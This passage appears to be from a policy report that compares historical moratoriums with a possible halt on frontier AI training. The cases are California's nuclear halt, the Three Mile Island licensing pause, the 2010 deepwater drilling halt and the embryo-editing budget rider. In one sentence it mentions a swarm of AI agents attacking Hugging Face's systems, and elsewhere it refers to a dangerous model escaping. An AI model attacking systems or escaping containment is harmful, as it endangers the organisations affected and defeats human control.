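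The federal regulator, the NRC, faced the same uncertainty about waste but kept licensing reactors. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked it to stop until it had established that permanent disposal was possible. The NRC refused because it thought work on disposal was progressing and temporary storage would be adequate in the meantime.

Fifty years later the federal government still has no permanent store for nuclear waste. In the 1980s it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the first site, and work there began in the 2000s under President George W. Bush. President Obama then withdrew support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later judged his reasons political rather than technical, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. The law still requires Yucca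 Mountain to be the first site, so officials cannot simply switch to another, and few politicians would volunteer a site in their own state.

California made the end of its halt depend on the federal government, which neither the state nor the utilities could force to act. California also set no date for reconsidering the condition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 demand for a halt until there is broad scientific consensus on safety has a similar weakness, since no person or body is responsible for producing that consensus. A condition that companies could meet themselves, such as passing a defined test, would be less likely to turn a moratorium into a ban.

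The halt also required little sacrifice from utilities. By 1986 no American utility had ordered a new reactor since 1978, Walker and Wellock report. Ralph Cavanagh, who worked on clean energy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, said that no power company in California had shown "the slightest interest" in building more, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). Cavanagh's side opposed nuclear power, however, and the companies' lack of interest was less clear in the 1970s. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before giving notice that it would apply for a certificate, and a trial court found that the utilities would revive their plans if the state's restrictions fell. But for most of its life the law restrained companies that had little wish to build, so its long survival is weak evidence that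 a halt could hold against AI companies that badly want to train their next models.

### The 1983 ruling on safety and economics

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act pre-empted (overrode) California's law. Congress can pre-empt state law by saying so in a statute, which it had not done here, or by regulating an area so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Even if Congress has done neither, a state law is also pre-empted if nobody can obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

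The justices unanimously upheld California's halt. Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government controls everything to do with radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a power plant, what kind it should be and what it may cost. He wrote that a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field". California's law survived because the state gave an economic reason for it. If reactors had nowhere to send their waste, their storage pools could fill up and they might have to shut down, with unpredictable costs. A state assembly committee had called the waste problem "largely economic".

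The utilities objected that related California laws explicitly mentioned safety. The Court declined to search for the state's true motive. White wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing them one at a time on economic grounds. He also found no conflict with the NRC's decision to keep licensing plants, because an NRC licence meant that a plant was safe enough to build but did not oblige anyone to build it.

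Congress had come close to ending the halt in 1982, when the Senate adopted an amendment declaring that a new federal waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The amendment would have formally met California's condition for lifting the halt, even though no repository existed. The House left it out to avoid pre-empting the states, and the final law followed the House version.

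Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should be free to refuse nuclear plants even out of fear of "a core meltdown or other nuclear catastrophe." On this view, the state decides whether to have reactors, and the NRC decides how companies must build and run them. He added that the majority had no need to discuss safety-based bans, because it had found that California's was economic. The other seven justices disagreed with him about safety-based bans, but his position is more sensible, because a state choosing its sources of power can't reasonably ignore their most obvious danger.

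A state's power to halt frontier AI would depend heavily on what Congress had already enacted. If Congress passed the law Amodei wants, with federal testing, audits and speed limits, a court might read it as taking over the field of AI safety. A state that then halted training for fear of catastrophe would be relying on the kind of reason that the 1983 ruling rejected. Congress could avoid this by writing into the law that states keep their powers, much as it did for electricity in 1954. Without such a broad federal law, the argument that the federal government has taken over the field would be much weaker.

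A state could also follow California and justify its restrictions on economic grounds. States have long controlled land use and the supply of electricity, so they could refuse new data centres because they would strain the grid or raise household bills. But a company could then train its next model in another state and still sell it to residents of the state that refused.

### States that stopped waiting

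Other states also restricted nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favours nuclear power, counts 14 states that adopted some form of restriction, while Energy Central's *States are lifting bans on nuclear power* counts 16. Six have repealed theirs in full, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026.

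Illinois lifted its moratorium on new reactors in steps. Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023 but agreed later that year to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). He signed a full repeal on 8 January 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. The American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) lists lower energy costs and a stronger grid among his reasons.

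New Jersey's law, like California's, had barred new nuclear plants until there was an approved method of waste disposal. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports that Governor Mikie Sherrill's office called this "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Under the law she signed in April 2026, the head of the state's environment department can approve a plant if its waste storage complies with NRC rules. This requirement is easier to meet than the old one, and plants elsewhere already meet it.

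California has been more cautious. Assembly member Lisa Calderon filed a bill in February 2026 that would have exempted certain reactor designs from the moratorium (American Nuclear Society, *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion*, 2026). In August the legislature passed a bill of hers that only commissions a study of partly lifting the moratorium (Penn, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, 2026). A similar study in Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its moratorium (Kaufman, *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*, 2026). Some Democrats in New York want a new moratorium.

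None of the six states repealed its law because the federal government had solved the waste problem. Supporters of repeal wanted more carbon-free electricity, partly for data centres, and many also hoped for jobs. High oil and gas prices and competition with China and Russia added to the pressure. These halts ended when legislators changed their minds about the drawbacks, regardless of the exit condition. A halt on AI with a demanding condition might end the same way, and probably sooner, because people would feel its drawbacks from the first month.

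### The pause after Three Mile Island

The NRC imposed a much shorter halt of its own. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted, though very little radiation escaped. The NRC then stopped issuing licences for new plants. It needed no new law, because no plant could start up without its approval.

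President Carter endorsed the pause in December but urged the NRC to finish its reforms within six months, because he wanted new plants to reduce dependence on foreign oil. In a letter to a member of the public the following April, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) said it was preparing an Action Plan with specific measures, criteria and deadlines. Before finishing the plan, it had already allowed the first reactor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Sequoyah plant to load fuel and run tests at low power, on 28 February. The first full-power licence followed in August 1980, 17 months after the accident and about two months after Carter's six-month target had passed. Over the next nine years the NRC licensed more than 40 other reactors.

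Unlike California with its halt, the NRC could end this pause through its own work. The accident had also revealed a fairly clear list of faults to correct. Operators needed better training, control rooms needed clearer instruments, and engineers had paid too little attention to small failures that grow into large ones. Companies with nearly finished plants were waiting for the result. An AI regulator might manage a similar pause after an accident whose causes investigators could trace, but it would first need a licensing power like the NRC's. Without such an accident, the regulator would find it much harder to decide what to require.

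One of the new rules gave states a way to help block a reactor on safety grounds, which the 1983 ruling had seemed to deny them. Each utility now had to work with state and local authorities on an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles of its plant, and the NRC could not force those authorities to take part. New York refused to take part for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that the island could not be evacuated after a major accident. The NRC granted Shoreham a low-power licence, but New York's refusal helped to keep the plant from ever going into service. The affair crippled the local utility financially and led to a state takeover, according to Canary Media.

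## The 2010 halt on deepwater drilling and the court that blocked it

In 2010 the US government again halted part of an industry after an accident. This time companies sued within two weeks, and a federal judge blocked the order. The Interior Department issued a nearly identical order 20 days later, which stayed in force until October. Slotkin's proposal for AI is similar because it would suddenly stop private companies from doing something they strongly want to do.

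### The accident and the May order

A blowout is an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well. On 20 April 2010 one destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that was finishing a well for BP in almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the sea for almost three months. The rig had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the sea floor that should seal a well in an emergency, but it failed, and for months nobody knew exactly why.

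President Obama gave Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, 30 days to report on what new precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar delivered the report on 27 May and ordered a six-month halt the next day. On 30 May Interior's offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, told companies to stop drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet and said it would not consider permits for more such wells. It also wrote to each operator of the 33 wells then under way.

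The order allowed much deepwater work to continue. Companies could keep pumping oil from 591 deepwater wells already in production, according to an inter-agency federal report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). BP could keep drilling the relief wells it needed to stop its leak, and crews partway through drilling other wells could continue until they could safely close them. An order that stopped AI training but let companies keep serving customers with finished models would make a similar distinction.

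The Interior Department needed no new law to halt deepwater drilling. Companies drill in federal waters under leases from the government and need permits for their wells. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets Interior suspend a company's operations when they threaten serious or immediate harm to people, property or the environment. Interior's regulations also allow a suspension so that companies can install safety equipment. Neither provision requires the government to estimate the probability of an accident.

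### The test in court

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for nearly all the operators that had to stop, sued on 7 June along with about 40 other companies. None of them owned the wells. They asked the court to lift the order, not to compensate them for taken property, which is a separate kind of claim. A halt on AI could likewise bring lawsuits from data-centre builders and chip suppliers as well as developers.

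Hornbeck argued that Interior had exceeded its powers and had not properly explained its decision. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, Martin Feldman (2010), the judge in New Orleans, decided only the second point. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside any that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Feldman explained how judges apply this standard.

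1. The judge looks at the record, which means the material the agency had when it decided. Reasons that the agency's lawyers think of later do not count.
2. The agency must have examined the relevant data and given an explanation that connects the facts it found to the choice it made.
3. The decision fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise. It can also fail if the agency never considered an obvious alternative.
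4. The judge may not ask whether he would have made the same choice. If he can follow the agency's reasoning, he should uphold the decision even if the agency explained it badly.

Hornbeck wanted the order lifted before a full trial, so it also had to meet the test for a preliminary injunction. It had to show that it would probably win and that, without an injunction, it faced harm that money could not easily repair. This harm had to outweigh any harm to the government, and the injunction could not damage the public interest.

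### Why one accident did not justify stopping every rig

Feldman granted the injunction on 22 June. He could see no relationship between Interior's findings and "the immense scope of the moratorium". The May report dealt with one accident on one company's well. It did not analyze the danger from the other rigs, most of which had passed inspection since the explosion. It also gave no timetable for carrying out the safety measures, so nothing in it explained why the halt should last six months.

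The depth limit was also a weakness, because the order applied from 500 feet, a figure that did not appear in the report. The report described the special risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water. Government lawyers pointed to tests of the blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the well. In one study the blades on three of six rigs had failed, and in a follow-up 7.5% of 214 pipe samples did not shear at the tested pressure. Feldman called the link between these results and a 500-foot limit "incomprehensible."

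He also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower order, such as suspending particular rigs until each met the new safety rules. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He found that Hornbeck and the others had already lost some contracts and would lose more, and that rigs would leave for other parts of the world.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that the judge had ignored the emergency and paid little attention to Congress's clear intention that Interior suspend drilling when the environment needed protection. David Guest, a lawyer for environmental groups on the government's side, returned to the aircraft comparison in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, saying that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable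 to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause.

Guest had the stronger argument in that exchange. When nobody knows why a machine failed, similar machines are suspect, and the clean inspections meant less than Feldman supposed because the Deepwater Horizon had passed its own. But Interior barely made this case in its May papers. Feldman had good grounds for ruling that the government had not explained itself, though his suggestions that the other rigs were safe had much less support.

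### The experts who had not agreed

The report's summary made matters worse for the government by stating, right after the recommendation to halt drilling, that seven experts chosen with the help of the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the report's recommendations. Five of the seven, along with three other reviewers, publicly disagreed with a blanket halt. According to Feldman, the draft they had seen proposed halting only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. He wrote that the episode might cause "some apprehension about the probity of the process".

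The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the error to one night of editing. At 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, Steve Black, Salazar's counsellor, sent the White House a draft with the halt on its first page. The sentence about peer review was on the second page, after a list of the safety measures that the experts had actually reviewed. At 2:13 a.m. a White House aide sent back a version that moved the sentence to directly after the halt, and Black noticed nothing wrong when he read it.

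Everyone the investigators interviewed at Interior denied intending to mislead and said they believed what happened was a mistake. Salazar apologised to the experts. The acting inspector general concluded that Interior had "not definitively violated" the Information Quality Act, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010). House Republicans were still pursuing the matter two years later.

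One reviewer criticized Interior for seeking expert review of every safety measure in the report but not of the halt, which was a far bigger decision. An agency that wanted to stop AI training would be tempted in the same way to cite experts in support of a halt when they had agreed only that the technology was dangerous. It would do better to ask them about the halt itself, including which companies it should cover and for how long, and to publish any dissent.

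### The July order

Most rigs stayed idle even after Feldman's ruling. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and six days later an Interior official repeated this to companies at a meeting in Washington. An industry lawyer who was there took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting, according to a later appeal ruling by Leslie Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. On 8 July the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to suspend the injunction, because Interior had not shown that drilling was about to resume. An AI company might more readily use a gap between an injunction and a new order, because restarting a training run from a saved copy is far easier than reopening a well.

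The second order, issued on 12 July, came with a much fuller explanation, though Southwick describes it as the same "in scope and substance" as the first. In *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar (2010) dropped the depth limit and instead applied the halt to wells with a blowout preventer on the sea floor or on a floating platform. This covered much the same wells in practice, since rigs usually have to float in water deeper than about 500 feet, but the halt was now defined by the source of the danger.

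Salazar gave three reasons and wrote that each was enough on its own. The first was that drilling might be unsafe across the industry. Only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, and new tests had found faults in those on BP's relief wells too. The second was that no company knew how to contain a deepwater blowout quickly. BP had been trying to contain its own for more than 80 days. The third was that BP's spill was using so many of the available skimmers, booms and crews that there might not be enough for another spill.

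He also answered Feldman on the inspections, conceding that 27 of the 29 rigs inspected since the accident had no violations and that the industry's safety record had been good. But he argued that inspectors had checked those rigs against inadequate rules, so a rig-by-rig approach could not ensure safety. He also considered it dangerous not to know what had caused the accident, because other crews might be doing exactly what BP's had done.

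Salazar set no numerical threshold for manageable risk, which is directly relevant to the objection that regulators cannot set one for a technology they do not understand. He wrote that the consequences of a blowout mattered regardless of its probability, and he listed what the government and the companies could do about the danger in a few months. He could write that list because engineers knew roughly what a safer well would look like. AI researchers have a less settled idea of what a safe model would look like, so an agency would find such a list much harder to write.

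Resilience's *This is now* (2010) reports that Salazar maintained the law did not require him to balance the threat against economic harm. Two days before the order, however, Michael Bromwich, the new head of the offshore regulator, had sent him a memo weighing the economic effects and the alternatives, according to Newsday's *Memo*.

No court ever decided whether the July order was lawful. Interior said it had relied on 618 new documents, but Feldman was sceptical, noting that nearly every statement in the July order had been anticipated in material available before the May order. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in September because the May order no longer existed, and Salazar lifted the July order before the courts could fully review it.

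### The contempt ruling

Hornbeck then asked for its legal fees, arguing that Interior had defied the injunction. Feldman agreed and found the department in civil contempt. He cited its failure to ask him to send the matter back before it acted, its repeated public promises to restore the halt, and its statements to the industry. He later approved an award of about $530,000.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed this by two votes to one in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, et al v. Salazar, et al* (2012). Judge Southwick's revised opinion, which replaced the first in April 2013, reached the same result. The injunction had barred Interior from enforcing the May order, but not from issuing another one, even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented because she thought the ruling might encourage people to find creative ways around court orders.

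Southwick stressed that Feldman had blocked the May order only for "a procedural failure to explain", and that "this would be a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that Interior lacked the power to stop all deepwater drilling. An agency can fix a poor explanation itself, as Interior did in three weeks, but it needs Congress to grant a power it lacks.

### What the halt cost

Bromwich's memo predicted that the halt would directly eliminate about 9,450 jobs and indirectly eliminate another 13,797, Fox News reported. The inter-agency report of 16 September estimated total job losses at only 8,000 to 12,000 and described them as temporary. Its estimate started from what companies would normally have spent on the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf in April.

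| Step in the federal estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Six months of spending without a halt | $4.82 billion |
| Spending with the halt | $2.87 billion |
| Wages that idle workers would still receive | $0.14 billion |
| Net loss of spending | $1.81 billion |
| Jobs lost, at one job for every $92,136 | about 19,700 |
| Jobs lost after a 40–60% adjustment | 8,000 to 12,000 |

The officials had better information than Bromwich. They had spoken to companies that knew about more than half of the larger floating rigs, and had learned that 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf and most crews still had jobs. They estimated that about 2,000 of 9,700 rig workers would be laid off or leave the region. Earlier studies had assumed nearly all would lose their jobs.

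The last step in the calculation is much less secure. The officials applied only 40 to 60% of the usual multiplier, which converts lost spending into lost jobs across the economy, and admitted they did not know the right fraction. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* criticized the estimate because most of its improvement on Interior's figure came from this assumption. A rival study by Joseph Mason of Louisiana State University estimated 19,536 lost jobs, almost exactly the federal figure before the adjustment. API, the oil industry's trade association, promoted Mason's study in *New Study* (2010).

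The officials made the adjustment because firms are reluctant to dismiss skilled people during a short halt, which the interviews supported, and because BP was spending billions on the clean-up. That spending may have kept some suppliers in business, but BP would have had to pay for the clean-up with or without a halt, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a halt when there is no spill.

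The available employment data suggested a small effect. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on offshore drilling, employment rose 0.7% between April and July, the same as in the state as a whole. Only 820 people claiming unemployment benefit in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas blamed the halt. But self-employed workers could not claim, and clean-up jobs may have hidden some losses. Officials expected small suppliers to suffer more than the large companies.

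Few people also applied to the $100 million fund that BP set up for rig workers who lost work because of the halt. Claims Journal (2010) reported that 356 had applied with nine days left, while the charity running the fund had expected up to 9,000. The charity planned to offer the remaining money to people in supporting jobs, such as crews on supply boats. If the government halted AI before any disaster, no company would have an obvious duty to pay, so the government would have to decide whether to compensate workers itself.

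Oil production barely changed. The officials expected the halt to cut it by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, or 0.09% of world demand, and thought companies would recover this oil later. The oil would still be under the Gulf after the halt, but an AI company might not recover its loss so easily if a foreign rival overtook it during a halt.

Companies told officials that they were keeping their staff because they expected the halt to end on time, but that they could not do so for much longer. A credible end date can therefore reduce layoffs during a halt. AI companies would probably also keep their researchers through a six-month pause, but they would have much less reason to if the halt lasted until scientists agreed on safety.

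### An early end and slow permits

Salazar had set 30 November as the end date but allowed himself to change it. He lifted the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then BP's well was sealed and many of the clean-up crews were free. Interior had issued new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and the major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a system to contain future blowouts. Salazar found in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* that the threat had been "sufficiently reduced", but he again gave no number.

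Drilling did not resume at once. Before the regulator would approve a well, the operator had to make an enforceable commitment that it could get containment equipment promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with all the rules. Interior had not yet finished the system for enforcing those commitments. It approved its first deepwater drilling permit since the accident on 28 February 2011, so for new wells the halt in effect lasted about three months past its planned end.

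The federal cost estimate assumed that companies would get permits as soon as the halt ended, though it acknowledged that delays could reduce long-run oil production more than the halt itself. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI pause would need to include the time regulators take to approve the first new training runs.

### How much of this applies to AI

The Interior Department already had nearly all the control it needed to halt drilling. It had leased the seabed to the companies, it issued their permits, and its inspectors could visit the few dozen huge rigs, whose locations were known. But American companies don't need a federal lease or permit to train an AI model. An agency that ordered them to stop would quickly face Hornbeck's other argument, that the agency had exceeded its powers. No court ruled on that argument in the drilling case.

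The evidence for an AI moratorium would also be weaker. Salazar could cite eleven deaths and an oil spill that was still growing, yet the district court blocked his moratorium. The swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems caused no comparable harm. Even after a worse attack, a judge could ask why a fault in one company's model justified stopping other companies.

Salazar's July memo suggests how an agency might answer. It could argue that the leading companies train their models in similar ways, that none of them could contain a dangerous model once it escaped, and that nobody knows what caused the fault. It would need evidence from several companies, much as Salazar cited faults in other blowout preventers. The auditors that the companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord might provide some, if they can share it with the government.

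Congress could avoid Feldman's test by ordering the halt itself, because arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to agencies, not statutes. But if the law let an agency decide when the halt begins, whom it covers or when it ends, companies could challenge each of those decisions as Hornbeck did.

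## Human embryo editing: a halt by refusing to read applications

Since December 2015, two sentences in the annual budget law for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have kept edited human embryos out of American fertility clinics. They forbid the FDA to acknowledge any application to try embryo editing on patients, and no trial can lawfully begin without the agency's permission. Unlike the pauses on research funding, this halt binds private companies as firmly as universities. Congress has tried and failed to pass a similar national halt on human cloning.

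### Why an edited embryo needs permission

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The most common tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, which disables or rewrites the gene. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells, a change the patient's children do not inherit. To edit an embryo, a clinic would create one by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), inject CRISPR into it and transfer it to the womb. The change could then reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations could inherit it. Biologists call this heritable genome editing.

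The enzyme may also cut in the wrong place, or change some of the embryo's cells and miss others. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that many researchers fear clinics would move from preventing disease to selecting for looks or intelligence.

Most couples have a safer option than editing: a clinic can test several of their embryos and transfer a healthy one. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, the gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov explained that if both parents carry one copy of a faulty gene, about one embryo in four will have the disease. Editing would mainly help the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, so the medical demand for it is small.

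No federal statute explicitly bans creating gene-edited babies. The FDA regulates a genetically altered embryo as a biological product, as it does gene therapies. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved product on people must first send the agency an application with the laboratory and animal evidence. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may start.

### Two sentences in a budget law

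A rider is a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject, often a spending bill that has to pass. The first sentence of the fiscal 2026 rider (U.S. Congress, 2026) bars the FDA from using its funds to "acknowledge receipt" of an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. With only this sentence, the FDA could not have objected to an application either, and the trial might have been free to begin after 30 days without a response. The second sentence prevents that by treating the application as never received and stating that the permission "may not go into effect."

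The rider excludes a whole category of trials regardless of the evidence, so Congress did not have to decide how much risk would be acceptable. The rider is also easier to apply than the 2014 definition of gain-of-function research, because a clinic knows beforehand whether it intends to alter an embryo's genes. But nobody at the FDA can examine an application and say what evidence would be good enough, so the agency would have little experience to draw on if Congress ever lifted the rider.

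Laboratory research can continue during the halt, provided nobody starts a pregnancy, so the technique can still improve. A separate rider from the 1990s bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but private money can pay for it. In 2017 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon reported correcting a heart-disease mutation in human embryos. After a team at Columbia University edited embryos more recently, Scientific American quoted a scientist who thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited such work in American academic laboratories. Mitalipov's experiments suggest that this agreement was already weak.

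### Temporary in form

The rider normally expires with the annual budget that contains it, so Congress has to renew it. The one serious attempt to drop it came in 2019, when Sanford Bishop, the Democratic chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, left it out of his bill. Robert Aderholt, a Republican, proposed putting it back. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the rider was a blanket denial regardless of the merits of each case, but she and Bishop accepted Aderholt's amendment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Bishop had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees that write health policy acted, but they still have not replaced it.

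Renewal is easy because the rider is one paragraph in a bill that also funds farm programmes, food inspection and the FDA. Few legislators would hold up that funding over embryo editing, and any who wanted to end the halt would have to be seen removing a safeguard. The rider expires every year, but an end date does little to make a halt temporary if renewing it takes less effort than letting it lapse. The rider also sets no condition for ending the halt. California's nuclear law did set one, without an end date, and it has lasted too.

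The rider was still in force on 5 December 2026, though only under a stopgap. Congress had enacted the fiscal 2026 version on 12 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) extends the FDA's funding to 11 December under the same conditions, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress passed a stopgap lasting until that day. One senator expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March. A full-year bill before Congress repeats the rider word for word. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed that bill on 4 June.

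If Congress misses the funding deadline, the rider will probably lapse when the funding does. This seems to have happened during the shutdown of October and November 2025, which lasted longer than the 30 days an application needs to take effect. Nobody is known to have tried to exploit the gap, and the FDA can still block an unsafe trial under its ordinary powers. A halt on AI that depended on yearly funding would have the same gap.

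### The cloning halts of 1997

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned by moving the nucleus of an adult's cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings. Because the ban did not reach private clinics, he asked everyone else to observe a voluntary moratorium while his bioethics commission studied the question. In June the commission recommended a law against creating a child by cloning, to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. That autumn a federation of American biology societies adopted its own five-year moratorium.

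Then Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist with no clinic and little money, announced that he would clone people, abroad if necessary. In response, the FDA claimed in 1998 that it already had jurisdiction. It argued that cloning a person was clinical research on a biological product and therefore required an application, which it would not approve while safety questions remained. Some legal scholars doubted that laws written for drugs and vaccines covered embryos. No court settled the matter, because nobody with a serious project challenged the agency.

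Congress meanwhile failed to pass a ban on human cloning, although nearly all its members wanted to prohibit cloning a baby. Many wanted to let scientists clone embryos for research on disease, while others wanted to ban that too. In February 1998 supporters of a broad ban got only 42 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate. The House passed broad bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate voted on neither. California imposed a five-year moratorium in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002.

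A halt on AI could fail in the same way. Legislators who agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable system may still disagree about whether to stop the research that leads to it, and each side may prefer no law to the other's version.

No one has shown that a cloned human has been born. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced a birth in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Clinton's request may have helped prevent one, but cloning was also very difficult. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and scientists did not report cloning monkeys by the same method until 2018. The episode is therefore weak evidence that private researchers will hold back from something they can do and badly want to do.

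### He Jiankui and the call for a global halt

Embryo editing was much easier than cloning. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins did not need this, because clinics already had reliable ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child. A third edited child was born later.

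China already had guidelines against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they did not stop He. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was doing, and none had raised a public alarm. The authorities acted only after the news was out. The guidelines carried no clear criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later amended its criminal code to cover implanting edited embryos.

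In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg, whose letter had begun the recombinant DNA pause in 1974. They wanted governments to promise, without a treaty, to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could approve a particular use if it did three things:

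- gave public notice and consulted other countries for about two years
- judged openly that the use was medically and ethically justified
- established that its own society broadly agreed

Laboratory research and the treatment of existing patients would continue.

Some of the field's leading figures refused to join. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR with Charpentier the following year, preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules that would be hard to revise as the science changed. Others pointed out that a voluntary promise would not stop another scientist from doing what He Jiankui had done.

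Doudna's objection applies better to the American rider than to the proposal in *Nature*, which had a time limit and a procedure for approving uses afterwards. The enforcement objection is stronger, but the signatories asked governments, not scientists, to make the promise, and governments can prosecute. In the same year, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead.

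Governments never adopted the global moratorium, though national rules cover much of the same ground. Fortune (2025) counts 70 countries that make embryo editing illegal or bar it through funding limits. In 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations representing scientists and large biotechnology companies called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The center campaigns against heritable editing, but the industry's support for a ban is still significant. The biotechnology companies make their money by treating existing patients and stand to lose if a botched embryo discredits gene editing, whereas leading AI companies that called for a moratorium would be asking to halt work on their main product.

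### Start-ups that looked abroad

Three American start-ups with plans to edit embryos became known in 2025 (Undark, 2026). Manhattan Genomics, also called Manhattan Project, was the most open about its aims. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light". The company closed after about four months, when Tie fell out with her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli. Hysolli partly blamed a separate Cayman Islands entity with the same name, which Tie said Hysolli had known about from the start. Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which was testing its methods on cells in New York in September 2026 (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

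The California company Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025 because it could not raise enough money. According to WIRED, its chief executive wrote in 2024 that a venture capitalist had flown him to Honduras, but the trip is not evidence of a plan to run trials there.

Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best-funded of the three, with $30 million from backers who include Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband. Katherine Long, one of the *Wall Street Journal* reporters who investigated the company, told KQED that it was exploring other places to conduct its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. She could not find out how this would work for American clients. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that the company had been quietly working towards the birth of an edited child. Executives had privately said that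 they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said the company would not attempt a birth until its research had shown that editing was safe. No public evidence shows that any of the three has edited an embryo for a pregnancy, in the United States or elsewhere.

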